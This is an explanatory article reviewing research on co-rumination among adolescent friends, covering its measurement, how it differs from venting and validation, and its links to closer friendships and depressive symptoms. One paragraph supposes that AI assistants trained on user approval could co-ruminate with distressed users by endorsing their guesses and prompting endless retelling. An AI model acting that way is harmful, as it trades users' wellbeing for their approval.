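# Co-rumination: friends who dwell on problems together, and whether AI assistants would do the same

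## What co-rumination is and how it is measured

Co-rumination is long, repetitive talk between two people about problems and bad feelings, in which each encourages the other to go on. Suppose fifteen-year-old Hanna finds out that a classmate gave a party and didn't invite her. After supper she goes to see her best friend, Ruth. They study the party photographs, ask each other why the girl did it, decide that she has disliked Hanna since the spring, and wonder who will drop Hanna next. When Ruth's brother invites them to watch a film, they say no, and Ruth asks Hanna to repeat what the girl said at school that week. Hanna goes home at eleven feeling closer to Ruth than ever, but worse about the party than when she arrived.

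Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, introduced the term "co-rumination" in 2002 in the journal *Child Development*, joining two mostly separate lines of research. Researchers on friendship had found that confiding in people brings them closer, and researchers on coping had found that dwelling on bad things leads to emotional trouble. Rose proposed that one kind of conversation does both, so a close friendship could also worsen mood somewhat.

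The coping side of co-rumination is rumination, which the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema defined in 1991 as a passive, inward focus on one's symptoms of depression and their causes and consequences. For example, a person might lie awake after a bad week asking why she is so tired and what will happen to her job, without doing anything about either. The friendship side is self-disclosure, which means telling another person private thoughts, feelings or experiences. It can be brief and doesn't have to be about problems. Preddy (2010), in *Why does this always happen to us?*, a master's thesis on college friends, gives career goals and political views as examples.

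Co-rumination combines the repetitive, negative focus of rumination with the confiding of self-disclosure. Rumination is a person's own thinking about their low mood, while co-rumination is a conversation between two people about either friend's problem or a problem they share.

Rose's data are consistent with this overlap. Balsamo, Carlucci and colleagues (2015), in *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas*, report that in her data co-rumination correlated at .46 with rumination and at .61 with self-disclosure. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores go together, with 0 meaning that one doesn't help predict the other and 1 meaning that they rise in perfect step. Its square gives the share of the differences among people that two measures have in common, here about 21 percent for rumination and 37 percent for self-disclosure, so co-rumination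 overlaps only partly with either. Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, tested this more directly with 345 students at the University at Buffalo. A statistical model that treated rumination and co-rumination as separate but related traits fit the data better than one that treated them as the same trait.

### The five marks

Rose defined co-rumination as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship" and listed five features of it. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* quotes both. Preddy's assistants had to identify most of these features in recorded conversations, and Preddy explains what counts as each one.

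The first is frequent problem talk. Hanna and Ruth would have to spend many evenings talking about problems, as they did about the party, and give up other things they enjoy. One item in Rose's questionnaire describes friends talking about a problem "no matter what else we could do instead".

The second is mutual encouragement. One or both friends keep the conversation on the problem, or bring it up again after the subject has changed, as Ruth does when she turns down the film and asks about the corridor. Her motive doesn't affect the coding, so a kind question that reopens the matter counts as much as a nosy one.

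Another part of co-rumination is repetition, or rehashing, in which friends go over the same problem, or the same piece of it, again and again. Hanna tells the corridor story a third time, though Ruth has already heard all of it. One questionnaire item describes friends who keep talking "even after we both know all of the details about what happened".

The fourth mark is speculation. Preddy's coders looked for talk about things the pair had no way of finding out, such as where a problem came from, why other people acted as they did, or what might follow. In Ruth's bedroom, the girls can't check a guess about a cause, such as "She has disliked me since the spring," or about a consequence, such as "The others will drop me next."

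The last is dwelling on bad feelings. Hanna says she felt humiliated, and the two spend the next half hour talking about how humiliating it was. The corresponding item is "we talk for a long time about how upset it has made us".

None of the five features in the definition involves solutions, and researchers are not quite consistent about how co-rumination relates to problem solving. Calmes and Roberts describe co-rumination as passive and relatively unconcerned with solving anything. Preddy's coders rated active problem solving separately, so a conversation could score high on both it and co-rumination. The word "excessively" is also vague, since the definition doesn't specify how much talk is too much. In practice, researchers have treated co-rumination as a matter of degree and asked people how much of it they do.

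### The questionnaire

Researchers mostly measure co-rumination with the Co-Rumination Questionnaire, which Rose wrote for the 2002 study. Respondents rate how well each of 27 statements describes the way they usually are with their best or closest friend of the same sex. The scale runs from 1 ("not at all true") through 3 ("somewhat true") to 5 ("really true"), as worded in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Van Zalk and Tillfors, 2017). The score is the average of the ratings.

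People who agree with one statement tend strongly to agree with the others, so researchers treat the questionnaire as a single scale. The score therefore does not show which features of co-rumination produced it. Friends who speculate at length about a problem can get the same score as friends who mostly dwell on their feelings.

Later researchers have shortened the list of statements and reworded them to ask about parents, romantic partners, roommates and, in Van Zalk and Tillfors's study of Swedish teenagers, friends known only online. In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews (2026) gave a nine-item form to 579 Finnish pupils, who were about 14 on average, and asked them to answer based on how they generally talk about problems with their closest friend. If a pupil gives the ratings 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 4, her average is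 4.0, which means that on average she finds the statements mostly true.

Hanna's 4.0 is high compared with the Finnish pupils' scores, which averaged 2.43 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 0.78. She is about two standard deviations above their average, which would put her above nearly all of her age group if scores follow a bell curve. Studies also calculate scores differently. *A Cross-Sectional Study Investigating Canadian and Australian Adolescents' Perceived Experiences of COVID-19* used a nine-item form and reported the sum, which would make Hanna's score 36. Some Dutch versions number the answers from 0 to 4, so the same answers would average 3.0.

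Such a score gives only one friend's view of something two people do. Malamut and Andrews asked pupils which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with. In 256 of the 690 cases where both pupils took part in the study, or 37 percent, the classmate did not name the pupil back. Hanna might report long mutual talks that Ruth would not describe that way. The questionnaire also asks about only one friend, but 56 percent of the Finnish pupils named two or more classmates they talked problems over with.

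The questionnaire score also does not record what the friends said to each other. Preddy filmed 42 pairs of college friends, giving each friend five minutes to discuss their own problems. Coders then rated each half of the conversation for every feature of co-rumination except frequency, which cannot be judged from a ten-minute film. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the friends' own questionnaire scores (.29), just short of statistical significance. A short talk on camera may be a poor sample of a friendship, so the weak correlation does not prove the questionnaire wrong. But if both methods measured the same thing well, their results should match more closely.

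Another problem with asking people how they "usually" are is that their answers don't show how much their co-rumination changes from day to day. *Decomposing Variance in Co-Rumination Using Dyadic Daily Diary Data* followed romantic couples through 14 days of diaries and found that the largest part of the variation in co-rumination, about a third, came from the same people doing more of it on some days than on others.

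Mood can also affect the answers. Malamut and Andrews point out that a teenager who is already depressed or anxious may report more co-rumination than she actually does. This matters for nearly every finding in the field, because the same person usually fills in both the co-rumination and symptom questionnaires.

### What Rose found in 2002

Rose wanted to explain why girls confide more in their friends and have closer friendships than boys, yet are more likely to experience depression. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* (Tompkins et al., 2011) cites figures that put girls' risk at two to three times that of boys by late adolescence. Psychologists generally expect support from friends to protect people against distress, so girls ought to be better protected than boys. Co-rumination could help to explain both the closer friendships and the higher rate of depression if girls do more of it, and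 if it brings friends closer while keeping their troubles in view.

Rose gave questionnaires to 608 American pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, roughly ages 8 to 15. She analysed only those whose best friend of the same sex had also named them as a friend. The pupils reported on co-rumination, self-disclosure, rumination, and the quality and closeness of the friendship. They also reported symptoms of depression and anxiety, which Rose combined into one score. Psychologists call these internalizing symptoms because the distress turns inward, in contrast with aggression or rule-breaking. Typical statements in such questionnaires, here from the Finnish study, are "I feel sad or empty" and "I worry when I go to bed at night". A high score is a sign of distress, not a diagnosis.

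Girls reported more co-rumination than boys, and the gap was wider among adolescents than among children. Adolescent girls also reported more co-rumination than younger girls did. Girls had closer and better friendships than boys, according to both them and their friends, and more internalizing symptoms. Younger pupils, however, reported more internalizing symptoms and rumination than adolescents did.

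Pupils who co-ruminated more had better friendships and more internalizing symptoms. Differences in co-rumination between girls and boys helped explain the gaps between them on both measures. The link with friendship was stronger among boys. Rose suggested that this kind of talk is unusual between boys, so a boy who has it may especially value the friend.

Rose then asked which ingredient did the work. She used regression, a method that puts two predictors into one equation and estimates what each contributes while the other is held constant. The results, as Preddy reports them:

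| What Rose tried to predict | Predictors in the equation | What she found |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship quality | Co-rumination and self-disclosure | Only self-disclosure predicted it |
| Friendship quality | Co-rumination and rumination | Only co-rumination predicted it |
| Internalizing symptoms | Co-rumination and self-disclosure | Only co-rumination predicted them |
| Internalizing symptoms | Co-rumination and rumination | Rumination predicted more symptoms, co-rumination fewer |

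The closeness, then, seems to come from the confiding, and the distress from what co-rumination shares with rumination. Surprisingly, the last row shows that among pupils who ruminated equally, those who co-ruminated more were in slightly better spirits. Rose thought this might be because they were also seeking support. The result doesn't show that co-rumination is harmless to people who don't brood alone. Evenings like Hanna's may teach a girl to go on brooding in bed afterwards, and if so, holding rumination constant leaves out the harm the talk does in this way. We can't tell from the equation whether this happens.

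Rose's study cannot show whether co-rumination makes girls unhappy, because it measured everything at one time. Unhappy girls may instead have more to talk about, or a third factor, such as a run of bad luck with friends, may cause both. In a longitudinal study, researchers measure the same people at least twice and test whether those who co-ruminated more at the start had a larger rise in symptoms later, given their initial symptoms. This establishes the order of events, but a third factor could still cause both. Rose and her colleagues published such a study in 2007 and others followed, with results that do not all agree.

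Most of this research concerns friends, but the five marks could also apply to other relationships. The Conversation's *When it comes to mental health* raises the possibility that a client and therapist might co-ruminate, building a strong relationship whether or not the client's symptoms improve. People now also type their troubles into AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which reply at any hour. An assistant has no similar troubles of its own to share, so half of the usual exchange is missing. It can still ask Hanna for more detail, suggest why the girl did it, and agree that it was cruel, for as long as she keeps typing. Companies also train these assistants partly on what users approve of. Rose's results give a reason to doubt that approval is a good measure of help, because pupils who co-ruminated more tended to think better of their friendships but also to report more symptoms.

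## How it differs from venting, validation and working on a problem

Most talk about problems is not co-rumination. Kovács, Kocsel and colleagues (2025), in *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition*, asked 178 Hungarian university students every evening for ten days whether they had discussed a problem with someone close to them that day. They had on 547 of 1,605 evenings, about a third. On those evenings they also rated how much they had gone over every part of the problem again and again, and how much they had talked about feeling bad. Total ratings ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, so some students had co-ruminated heavily and others had simply talked.

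When Hanna first tells Ruth about the party, she is disclosing something private, which need not have any of the five marks of co-rumination. She can say it once, in two minutes, and then ask about the homework. Malamut and Andrews separated confiding from co-rumination in their Finnish survey. Pupils named the classmates they confided in and answered four questions about co-rumination with each one. Those who named more classmates had slightly fewer internalizing symptoms (standardized coefficient −.12), while those who co-ruminated more with the people they named had more symptoms (.22).

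The link between having more confidants and fewer symptoms is weak. In a second survey two to four weeks later, it was significant only after the researchers controlled for age and gender. It remained when they controlled for the number of friends, so it did not simply reflect popularity. *Online support seeking, co-rumination, and mental health in adolescent girls* similarly reports that, with co-rumination held constant, girls who turned to friends more often about social troubles had less depression and anxiety.

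### Talk that lacks some of the marks

Venting means expressing strong feelings to get relief from them. Kovács and colleagues note that a person who is venting, like one who is co-ruminating, discloses a great deal and concentrates on emotion, but cares more about the relief than about the listener's response. Venting therefore doesn't need mutual encouragement, and Hanna could do it in her diary. A single outburst also lacks frequent problem talk and rehashing, and Hanna can shout that she hates the whole class without guessing at anyone's motives.

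Hanna might instead bring up the party again every night while Ruth listens politely and never asks for more. Researchers call this verbal rumination, or social rumination. It can have four of the five marks of co-rumination, lacking only the mutual encouragement. *Verbal rumination in close relationships* (2009) introduced the term with a broader meaning, repetitive talk that may be unpleasant for both people, and divided it into four types. Three are gloomy: rehashing past events, predicting bad ones, and fretting. The fourth is repetitive talk about happy events. Later researchers leave this type out and define verbal rumination as repeated disclosure of problems or negative emotions.

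A kind listener does not seem to remove the harmful effects of verbal rumination. *You Need to Stop Talking About This!* reports an experiment in which 233 young adults each talked about something they had recently been verbally ruminating about. The researchers had trained another 233 people to respond with either good or poor support. Speakers who received poor support became more anxious and less satisfied with the friendship. Those who received good support became more satisfied, but their anxiety did not fall significantly. People who verbally ruminated more also brooded more after the conversation, whichever kind of support they received. The researchers randomly assigned the support but not the amount of verbal rumination, so an existing tendency to brood may explain that last result.

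Verbal rumination becomes co-rumination when the listener joins in. *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* used this distinction to study 85 pairs of college-aged friends, most of them white women. Each pair discussed a problem for eight minutes, then watched the recording and rated their own social rumination in every half-minute. Only stretches in which both friends' ratings were high counted as co-rumination. The paper reports that the more a pair got stuck in such stretches, the more responsive each friend found the other and the more they both thought the problem was solved. When only the friend with the problem was stuck, only that friend thought the problem was more solved. These impressions come from just after a short talk and don't show whether the friends felt better the next day.

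Excessive reassurance seeking is repetitive, like co-rumination. Hanna texts Ruth to ask whether Ruth still likes her, Ruth says that of course she does, and an hour later Hanna asks again. *Excessive Reassurance Seeking* reports six studies of the habit, two of which showed that researchers can measure it consistently and tell it apart from related ways of dealing with people. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) combined 38 studies with 6,973 participants and found a correlation of .32 between reassurance seeking and depression. Unlike co-rumination, Hanna's question needs no speculation about causes or long talk about feelings. The two friends also don't encourage each other to keep discussing the problem, because Ruth answers to settle the matter. Kovács and colleagues mention some evidence that people who seek more reassurance also co-ruminate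 more.

Joint problem solving is harder to separate from co-rumination, because two friends can work on a problem often, at length and with plenty of mutual encouragement. Malamut and Andrews call it "co-problem-solving" and list it, with "co-distracting", as something friends may do instead of co-ruminating. If Hanna and Ruth work out what Hanna will say to the classmate on Monday, and on Monday evening discuss how it went, they return to the same problem with something new to discuss, so they don't rehash it. They can also check their guesses, and they need not dwell on the hurt.

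Most real conversations probably mix these kinds of talk. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, a paper on a trial in Dutch schools, notes that co-rumination raises anger, sadness and nervousness particularly when the friends don't try to move on to distraction or problem solving. On that account, it matters that Ruth turned down the film, because it would have been a distraction.

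### Three things a listener can do

A listener who takes a friend's side may be doing any of three things, which people easily confuse. The first is emotional validation, telling someone that their feeling is understandable. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "It makes sense that you feel frustrated". The second is endorsement, agreeing with the person's appraisal (their view of what happened, who caused it and what will follow). The third is encouraging more of the same talk by asking for the story again, offering a new guess or returning to the hurt.

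Suppose Hanna says that the girl left her out because she has hated her since the spring. Here are four replies Ruth could give.

| Ruth's reply | Validates the feeling | Endorses the appraisal | Encourages more of the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She has hated you for ages. What exactly did she say on Thursday?" | Not in words | Yes | Yes |
| "Of course you're hurt. Anyone would be." | Yes | No | Not by itself |
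| "Of course you're hurt. But didn't she only ask people from the swimming club?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Ask her about it on Monday." | No | No | No |

Only the first reply is co-ruminative. It gives Hanna a reason to repeat a story that Ruth already knows, and it confirms a guess that neither of them can check. One such reply isn't excessive discussion, but a long evening of them would have every feature of co-rumination except perhaps frequency.

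The second reply is emotional validation, and its effect depends on what Hanna does next. She may feel understood and let the subject go. If she keeps retelling the story and Ruth gives the same reply each time, the conversation becomes verbal rumination with a kind listener. It could even become co-rumination, however kind Ruth's motive, if Hanna takes each "of course you're hurt" as an invitation to go on.

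The third reply validates Hanna's hurt, then reframes the event by offering another explanation, which she can check by finding out who went to the party. The two may still talk for an hour, but they now have a new possibility to discuss. The last reply is advice, a form of problem solving. If it comes too early, Hanna may tell the story again because she thinks Ruth hasn't taken it in. Advice can also endorse Hanna's view of what happened, as it would if Ruth told her never to speak to the girl again.

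One person's verbal rumination becomes co-rumination when a friend encourages them to rehash the problem, speculate about it or dwell on it. Encouragement alone isn't enough, because friends who are solving a problem encourage each other too.

Friends can co-ruminate without endorsing each other's views, and none of the five marks mentions agreement. Suppose Ruth doubts that the girl hates Hanna and suspects that the girl's mother wrote the guest list. Hanna says the mother has never liked her either, Ruth wonders why Lena got an invitation in that case, and at eleven o'clock they are still arguing about it. They have co-ruminated all evening while disagreeing. Ruth could also endorse Hanna's view without co-ruminating, by saying "Yes, that was cruel" and then going downstairs to watch the film.

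Endorsement probably makes co-rumination easier to keep up, though. Once the girls agree that the classmate hates Hanna, they have no reason to check whether it's true and can go on to wonder who else hates her. If a friend keeps raising doubts, Hanna may eventually prefer to talk to someone else.

In practice, validation and endorsement can be hard to tell apart. Pang and colleagues also cite a broader definition of validation from psychotherapy, in which the therapist acknowledges the patient's thoughts and actions as well as their emotions. "It makes sense that you think she hates you" could be a remark about Hanna's state of mind or a polite way of agreeing with her. People can recognize validation fairly reliably, but they agree less about when to offer it. When Pang and colleagues asked raters whether particular replies were validating, the raters' agreement was .75 on a scale where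 1 is perfect. It fell to .45 when the question was whether a validating reply should come next.

### Co-brooding and co-reflection

Friends who encourage each other to talk about a problem may be dwelling on it or trying to understand it. In 2003, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema split rumination into brooding, which is passive, and reflection, a more deliberate effort to understand one's mood. Brooding is consistently associated with more depressive symptoms, while reflection seems harmless or even mildly helpful. Bastin, Vanhalst and colleagues (2017) applied the same division to conversations between friends in *Co-Brooding and Co-Reflection as Differential Predictors of Depressive Symptoms and Friendship Quality*. They distinguished co-brooding, in which friends passively linger on bad feelings and imagine the worst, from co-reflection, in which they actively try to understand the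 problem and its causes.

Bastin and colleagues measured co-brooding and co-reflection with twelve statements from Rose's questionnaire, six for each. One co-brooding statement is about trying to work out "every one of the bad things that might happen because of the problem". One co-reflection statement is about discussing "all of the reasons why the problem might have happened". This splits speculation, one of the five marks, into speculation about consequences and speculation about causes. Hanna is closer to co-brooding when she asks who will drop her next, and closer to co-reflection when she asks why the girl did it.

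The researchers surveyed 465 pupils at schools in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and surveyed nearly all of them again two months later. They analysed the 313 who named the same best friend both times. These pupils were aged 9 to 17, and about half were girls. They reported on their conversations, their depressive symptoms and the quality of the friendship. The researchers controlled for how much each pupil brooded and reflected alone and, when predicting later symptoms, for earlier symptoms too. The standardized coefficients for depressive symptoms were as follows.

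| Predictor | Girls, same time | Boys, same time | Girls, two months later | Boys, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-brooding | .41 | .01 | .16 | −.18 |
| Co-reflection | −.38 | .00 | −.17 | .17 |

Girls who co-brooded more had more symptoms, and girls who co-reflected more had fewer. For boys, none of the coefficients was statistically significant. The later result for girls' co-brooding fell just short of significance (p = .06), but was significant in a version of the analysis that used five separate measures of friendship.

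Boys and girls who did more co-reflection also reported more help, security, closeness and companionship in their friendship. Co-brooding predicted none of these, and there was weak evidence that it predicted more conflict two months later. These results suggest that friends might get the closeness without the distress if they stuck to trying to understand their problems.

But the results for later symptoms are fragile. Most pupils had few symptoms, so the researchers took the logarithm of the symptom scores to make their distribution more regular. When they repeated the analysis with the original scores, neither kind of talk predicted later symptoms in girls or boys, though the results for symptoms measured at the same time held up. The researchers also left out 127 pupils who had changed best friends, and the pupils left out had more symptoms on average. A 2014 study by Bastin and colleagues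 did find that co-brooding predicted a relative rise in symptoms over three months and co-reflection a relative fall, so the 2017 study isn't the only evidence that the two differ.

A more basic difficulty is that the two scales correlated at .86, so they shared about 74 percent of their variation. Pupils who co-brooded a lot nearly always co-reflected a lot too. Taken alone, co-reflection was associated with slightly more symptoms (.14), as was co-brooding (.24). Co-reflection looks protective only among pupils who co-brood equally. The finding is therefore about the balance between the two kinds of talk, and few pupils lean far either way. Junkins and Haeffel (2017), in *Rumination*, give another reason for caution. They studied private thinking and concluded that reflection can amplify the depressive effect of brooding.

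The split between co-brooding and co-reflection also matters for the word "excessively" in Rose's definition, because a girl can talk about problems more than most girls do and still have nearly average expected symptoms. If she scores one standard deviation above average on both scales and ruminates alone as much as other girls do, her co-brooding adds .41 of a standard deviation to her expected symptoms and her co-reflection subtracts .38, based on the girls' coefficients for symptoms measured at the same time.

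If that is right, "excessive" can't just mean "a lot". In *The Costs and Benefits of Co‐Rumination*, Rose (2021) writes that seeking support goes with well-being but that talking about problems can become harmful at "a perseverative extreme". To perseverate is to keep doing something after it has stopped being useful. On this reading, a talk becomes excessive when it continues without producing a new fact, another way to see the event or a decision. An hour could be too long for the party, while three hours might not be too long for a harder problem. The questionnaire statement closest to this reading is the one about friends who keep talking after both know all the details. How much friends talk may still matter, because this equation, like Rose's, misses any harm that comes through brooding alone afterwards.

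### Hard cases

Friends can co-ruminate about a justified grievance, because the definition of co-rumination doesn't depend on whether the complaint is true. Balsamo and colleagues also use the example of a missing party invitation, which they call a "perceived slight". Suppose Hanna perceived it correctly, and the classmate told two other girls that she had left Hanna out on purpose. The swimming-club explanation would be false and Ruth would be right to agree with Hanna, but Hanna and Ruth could still co-ruminate about it.

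Co-rumination may be more useful when the grievance is justified, because there is something to object to. In *Beyond the Trade-Off*, DiGiovanni (2025) studied co-rumination about social and political issues around the 2024 US presidential election. People took more political action on days and in weeks when they co-ruminated more than usual. It isn't clear which came first, since attending a rally also gives people more to talk about. Still, the result fits poorly with the view that co-rumination is inherently passive.

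Suppose instead that Hanna's father died last week. Every evening she tells Ruth about the hospital, wonders whether the doctors could have caught it sooner, and cries, and Ruth asks her to go on. All five marks are present, but hardly anyone would call this excessive. The definition works here only if "excessive" depends on what happened and how long ago.

Horn and Maercker (2016), in *Intra- and interpersonal emotion regulation and adjustment symptoms in couples*, offer a possible test. They studied 146 people who were still affected by a stressful event from the past year, and measured co-brooding with statements such as telling a partner the same things repeatedly "even though I know that this does not make a difference". A grieving daughter who feels that each telling does make a difference would not agree with that statement. People who agreed more with the co-brooding statements had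 more symptoms of depression and more difficulty adjusting to the event. But only some participants were bereaved, and the most common troubles were work stress and conflict with a partner, so the study can't show when talk about a death becomes harmful.

Horn and Maercker also use "co-brooding" in a different sense from Bastin and colleagues. Several of Horn and Maercker's statements describe a partner who fails to understand, or a speaker who ignores the partner's comments. Neither person in such a conversation is urging the other on, so it is closer to verbal rumination than to Hanna and Ruth's evening.

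If Hanna's brother has an illness that doctors can't cure, she and Ruth can't fix it, so a lack of problem solving can't be what makes their talk co-ruminative. They would be co-ruminating if they spent each evening predicting how much worse he will get. They could instead talk about what he can still enjoy, or go and watch the film with him. Horn and Maercker asked participants about "co-reappraisal", which means talking with a partner to see a situation differently, and found that women who did more of it had fewer symptoms.

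**Two friends with the same trouble.** Suppose the classmate left Ruth out too. When either girl talks about her own hurt, she now invites the other to talk about hers. Each is also likely to agree with the other's view of what happened, because she shares it, and neither can offer an outsider's view. By the definition, co-rumination should come most easily in this situation.

But evidence from people who share a trouble is more encouraging. *Talking about problems in online health communities* (2024) followed people who posted in these communities. Users who verbally ruminated in a thread's opening message were more likely to ruminate again, and to report a bad mood, in the next thread they started. Both were less likely when other members had replied with co-rumination. Those replies may include information from people who have been ill for longer, whereas Ruth has no comparable information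 about the party. The study was observational, so users who received co-ruminating replies may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

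## What studies of young people found: closer friendships and more symptoms

Rose's 2002 study found that young people who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. It did not show whether co-rumination produced both, one or neither. To test this, researchers have followed the same young people over months or years, and their results support an effect on closeness more than an effect on symptoms.

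### A loop in girls' friendships

Rose, Carlson and Waller published one such follow-up, *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination*, in 2007. They surveyed pupils in the same four grades as Rose had in 2002, then again six months later. Girls who co-ruminated more at the first survey had a larger rise in depression and anxiety by the second, and their friendships improved more. Girls who were more depressed at the first survey, or who had better friendships, also increased their co-rumination more. So did more anxious girls, but only if they had a high-quality friendship.

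Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007) outlines how these links can form a loop. Co-rumination improves the friendship, and the better friendship leads to more co-rumination and so to more symptoms. Hanna's evening talking about the party would leave her closer to Ruth but in a slightly lower mood. She would then have more troubles to talk about and be more likely to take them to Ruth. Because she would feel closer to Ruth each time, she would have no obvious reason to stop.

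The loop can't be very strong, though. *Co-rumination and Lifetime History of Depressive Disorders in Children* (Stone, Uhrlass and Gibb, 2010) cites a correlation of .54 between the pupils' co-rumination scores at the start and end of the six months. Many pupils who co-ruminated a lot at the start must therefore have done less of it, relative to the others, by the end.

For boys, co-rumination predicted better friendships but no rise in depression or anxiety. This is the best-known difference between girls and boys in the field, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds because, as Stone and colleagues point out, the formal test of whether the girls' and boys' results differed was not statistically significant. A link can be significant among girls but not among boys even when the true links are nearly equal, because chance affects both estimates.

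### Closer friendships

The link between co-rumination and closeness has held up well when researchers ask about one friend. Van Zalk and Tillfors surveyed their 526 Swedish teenagers three times, eight months apart, about the best friend they knew only online. At each survey, co-rumination with that friend correlated between .53 and .59 with friendship quality, meaning how much support and trust the teenager felt. Co-rumination also predicted better friendship quality eight months later (standardized coefficients of .28 and .27 for the two intervals). The researchers controlled for earlier friendship quality, depressive symptoms, social anxiety and whether the friendship had lasted.

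However, 351 of the 526 teenagers reported no lasting best friend online, so many of them may have described different friends at different surveys. For those who did, the result can't mean that talking with one friend improved that friendship. It may mean that teenagers who co-ruminate readily also make friendships that feel close, or notice the closeness more.

In the Finnish survey by Malamut and Andrews, pupils also rated how close and satisfying their friendships in the class were. The table shows these results beside those for symptoms. The standardized coefficients come from separate equations for each predictor.

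| Predictor | Closeness and satisfaction | Internalizing symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classmates the pupil discussed problems with | .19 | −.12 |
| Average co-rumination with those classmates | .20 | .22 |

Confiding in more classmates and co-ruminating more with them were about equally associated with closeness. A pupil who scored one point higher on the 1-to-5 co-rumination scale rated the closeness of her friendships 0.20 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale, and each additional confidant went with a rating 0.10 points higher. Two more confidants therefore went with about as much extra closeness as one more point of co-rumination, but with slightly fewer symptoms, while co-rumination went with more.

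The researchers compared different pupils at one time, and a pupil with many confidants may be cheerful and well liked to begin with, so Hanna wouldn't necessarily gain as much by talking briefly to two more classmates. But the comparison fits Rose's regressions, in which closeness was associated with self-disclosure and not with the features specific to co-rumination. Pupils also reported more co-rumination with classmates who named them back (an average of 3.61) than with those who did not (3.09), as one would expect if co-rumination happens mostly in friendships where both confide.

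The most demanding test of the closeness claim compares each person with themselves over time. *More benefits than costs* (2025) surveyed 510 Dutch adolescents four times, in two groups with average ages of 11.6 and 17.8. Adolescents who generally co-ruminated more than others had better friendships and more depressive symptoms, the usual trade-off. Adolescents also had better friendships at times when they co-ruminated more than they normally did. But more co-rumination at one survey did not predict a better friendship at the next, so the study supports a link between the two without showing which comes first.

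Young people who co-ruminate may have closer friendships but fewer of them. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* surveyed 146 high-school pupils, and those who co-ruminated more reported having fewer friends. Their teachers also rated them as less accepted by their peers. Starr and Davila's *Clarifying co-rumination* (2009) followed 83 girls in the seventh and eighth grades. Those who co-ruminated more had better friendships at the start but had lost friends a year later. Perhaps other girls tire of hearing about the same problems, or two friends who spend every evening on their troubles have little time for anyone else. *A Closer Look* adds that the friends who remain may be the ones most prone to co-rumination or distress themselves. Hanna could be closer to Ruth than ever and still have fewer people to go to if they fell out.

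### More symptoms

The symptom claim rests on many more studies, which researchers have combined in meta-analyses that average the results. One meta-analysis covered 38 studies with 12,829 children, adolescents and young adults. The average correlation between co-rumination and internalizing problems ranged from .14 to .26, depending on the kind of problem measured. More recently, Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 66 studies with 27,794 participants. They found a correlation of .128 with depressive symptoms, and the data were compatible with values from .106 to .150. This link is small, but with so many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

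A correlation of .128 means that differences in co-rumination are associated with under 2 percent of the variation in depressive symptoms. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 pupils who co-ruminate more than the typical pupil would have more depressive symptoms than the typical pupil, compared with about 46 of every 100 who co-ruminate less. Hanna's co-rumination score is two standard deviations above average, so the best guess is that she has more symptoms than about 60 pupils in 100, compared with 50 if her score were unknown.

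Because the link between co-rumination and depression is small, a teacher or parent could not identify depressed pupils by asking who talks about problems all evening. If co-rumination causes depression, even a small effect could matter across a whole population, because so many young people do some of it.

The way researchers measure co-rumination affects the size of its link with symptoms. Dong and colleagues found a stronger link in studies that used Rose's original questionnaire than in studies that used other versions or coded recorded talk, though the difference was only marginally significant. In Malamut and Andrews's data, answers to the usual questions about the closest friend correlated .30 with symptoms, while ratings of named classmates correlated .22. Low mood may affect answers to a general question about how one "usually" talks more than it affects ratings of specific classmates.

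Both meta-analyses mostly concern the weaker form of the claim. The earlier one used only results measured at a single time. Follow-ups disagree about the stronger form:

| Follow-up | Young people | Interval | Later friendship | Later depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, Carlson and Waller | American pupils in four grades, third to ninth | 6 months | Better, for girls and boys | Rise for girls, none for boys |
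| *Clarifying co-rumination* | 83 American girls | 1 year | Fewer friends | No average change |
| Van Zalk and Tillfors | 526 Swedish teenagers | Two intervals of 8 months | Better (.28 and .27) | No change (−.02 and .02) |
| *More benefits than costs* | 510 Dutch adolescents | Four surveys | No change | No change |

According to Stone and colleagues, another follow-up study, published by Hankin, Stone and Wright in 2010, found that co-rumination predicted rising depressive symptoms equally for girls and boys.

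Some of the disagreement may be chance. If the true correlation is about .13, a study of 83 girls would fail to detect it about four times in five. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Swedish and Dutch results, because those studies were six times as large and the Swedish coefficients are close to zero. But it is also harder to find a link in a follow-up study than in a single survey. Symptoms change slowly (in the Finnish data, scores two to four weeks apart correlated at .79), so once researchers control for earlier symptoms, little change is left for co-rumination to predict.

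### Diagnosed depression

Stone, Uhrlass and Gibb, at Binghamton University in New York, studied diagnosed depression instead of symptom scores. They used clinical interviews to ask 81 children aged 9 to 14 and their mothers about depressive disorders the children had ever had. Nineteen children, about 23 percent, had had at least one. Each one-unit rise in co-rumination score was associated with about twice the odds of having had a depressive disorder (odds ratio 2.07). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a child with a 23 percent chance, a score one unit higher would correspond to a chance of about 39 percent. The estimate is imprecise, since the data were compatible with odds ratios from 1.04 to 4.12.

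The link remained when the researchers left out the five children who were depressed at the time and controlled for the others' current symptoms (odds ratio 2.39), so it isn't just that unhappy children describe their friendships gloomily. But the study compared current co-rumination with past depression, and the depression may have changed the children in ways that led them to co-ruminate. Stone and colleagues call this the scar hypothesis and mention earlier research in which adolescents who had recovered from depression relied on other people too much. A girl who was ill at ten, for example, may have learned then to talk everything through with a friend.

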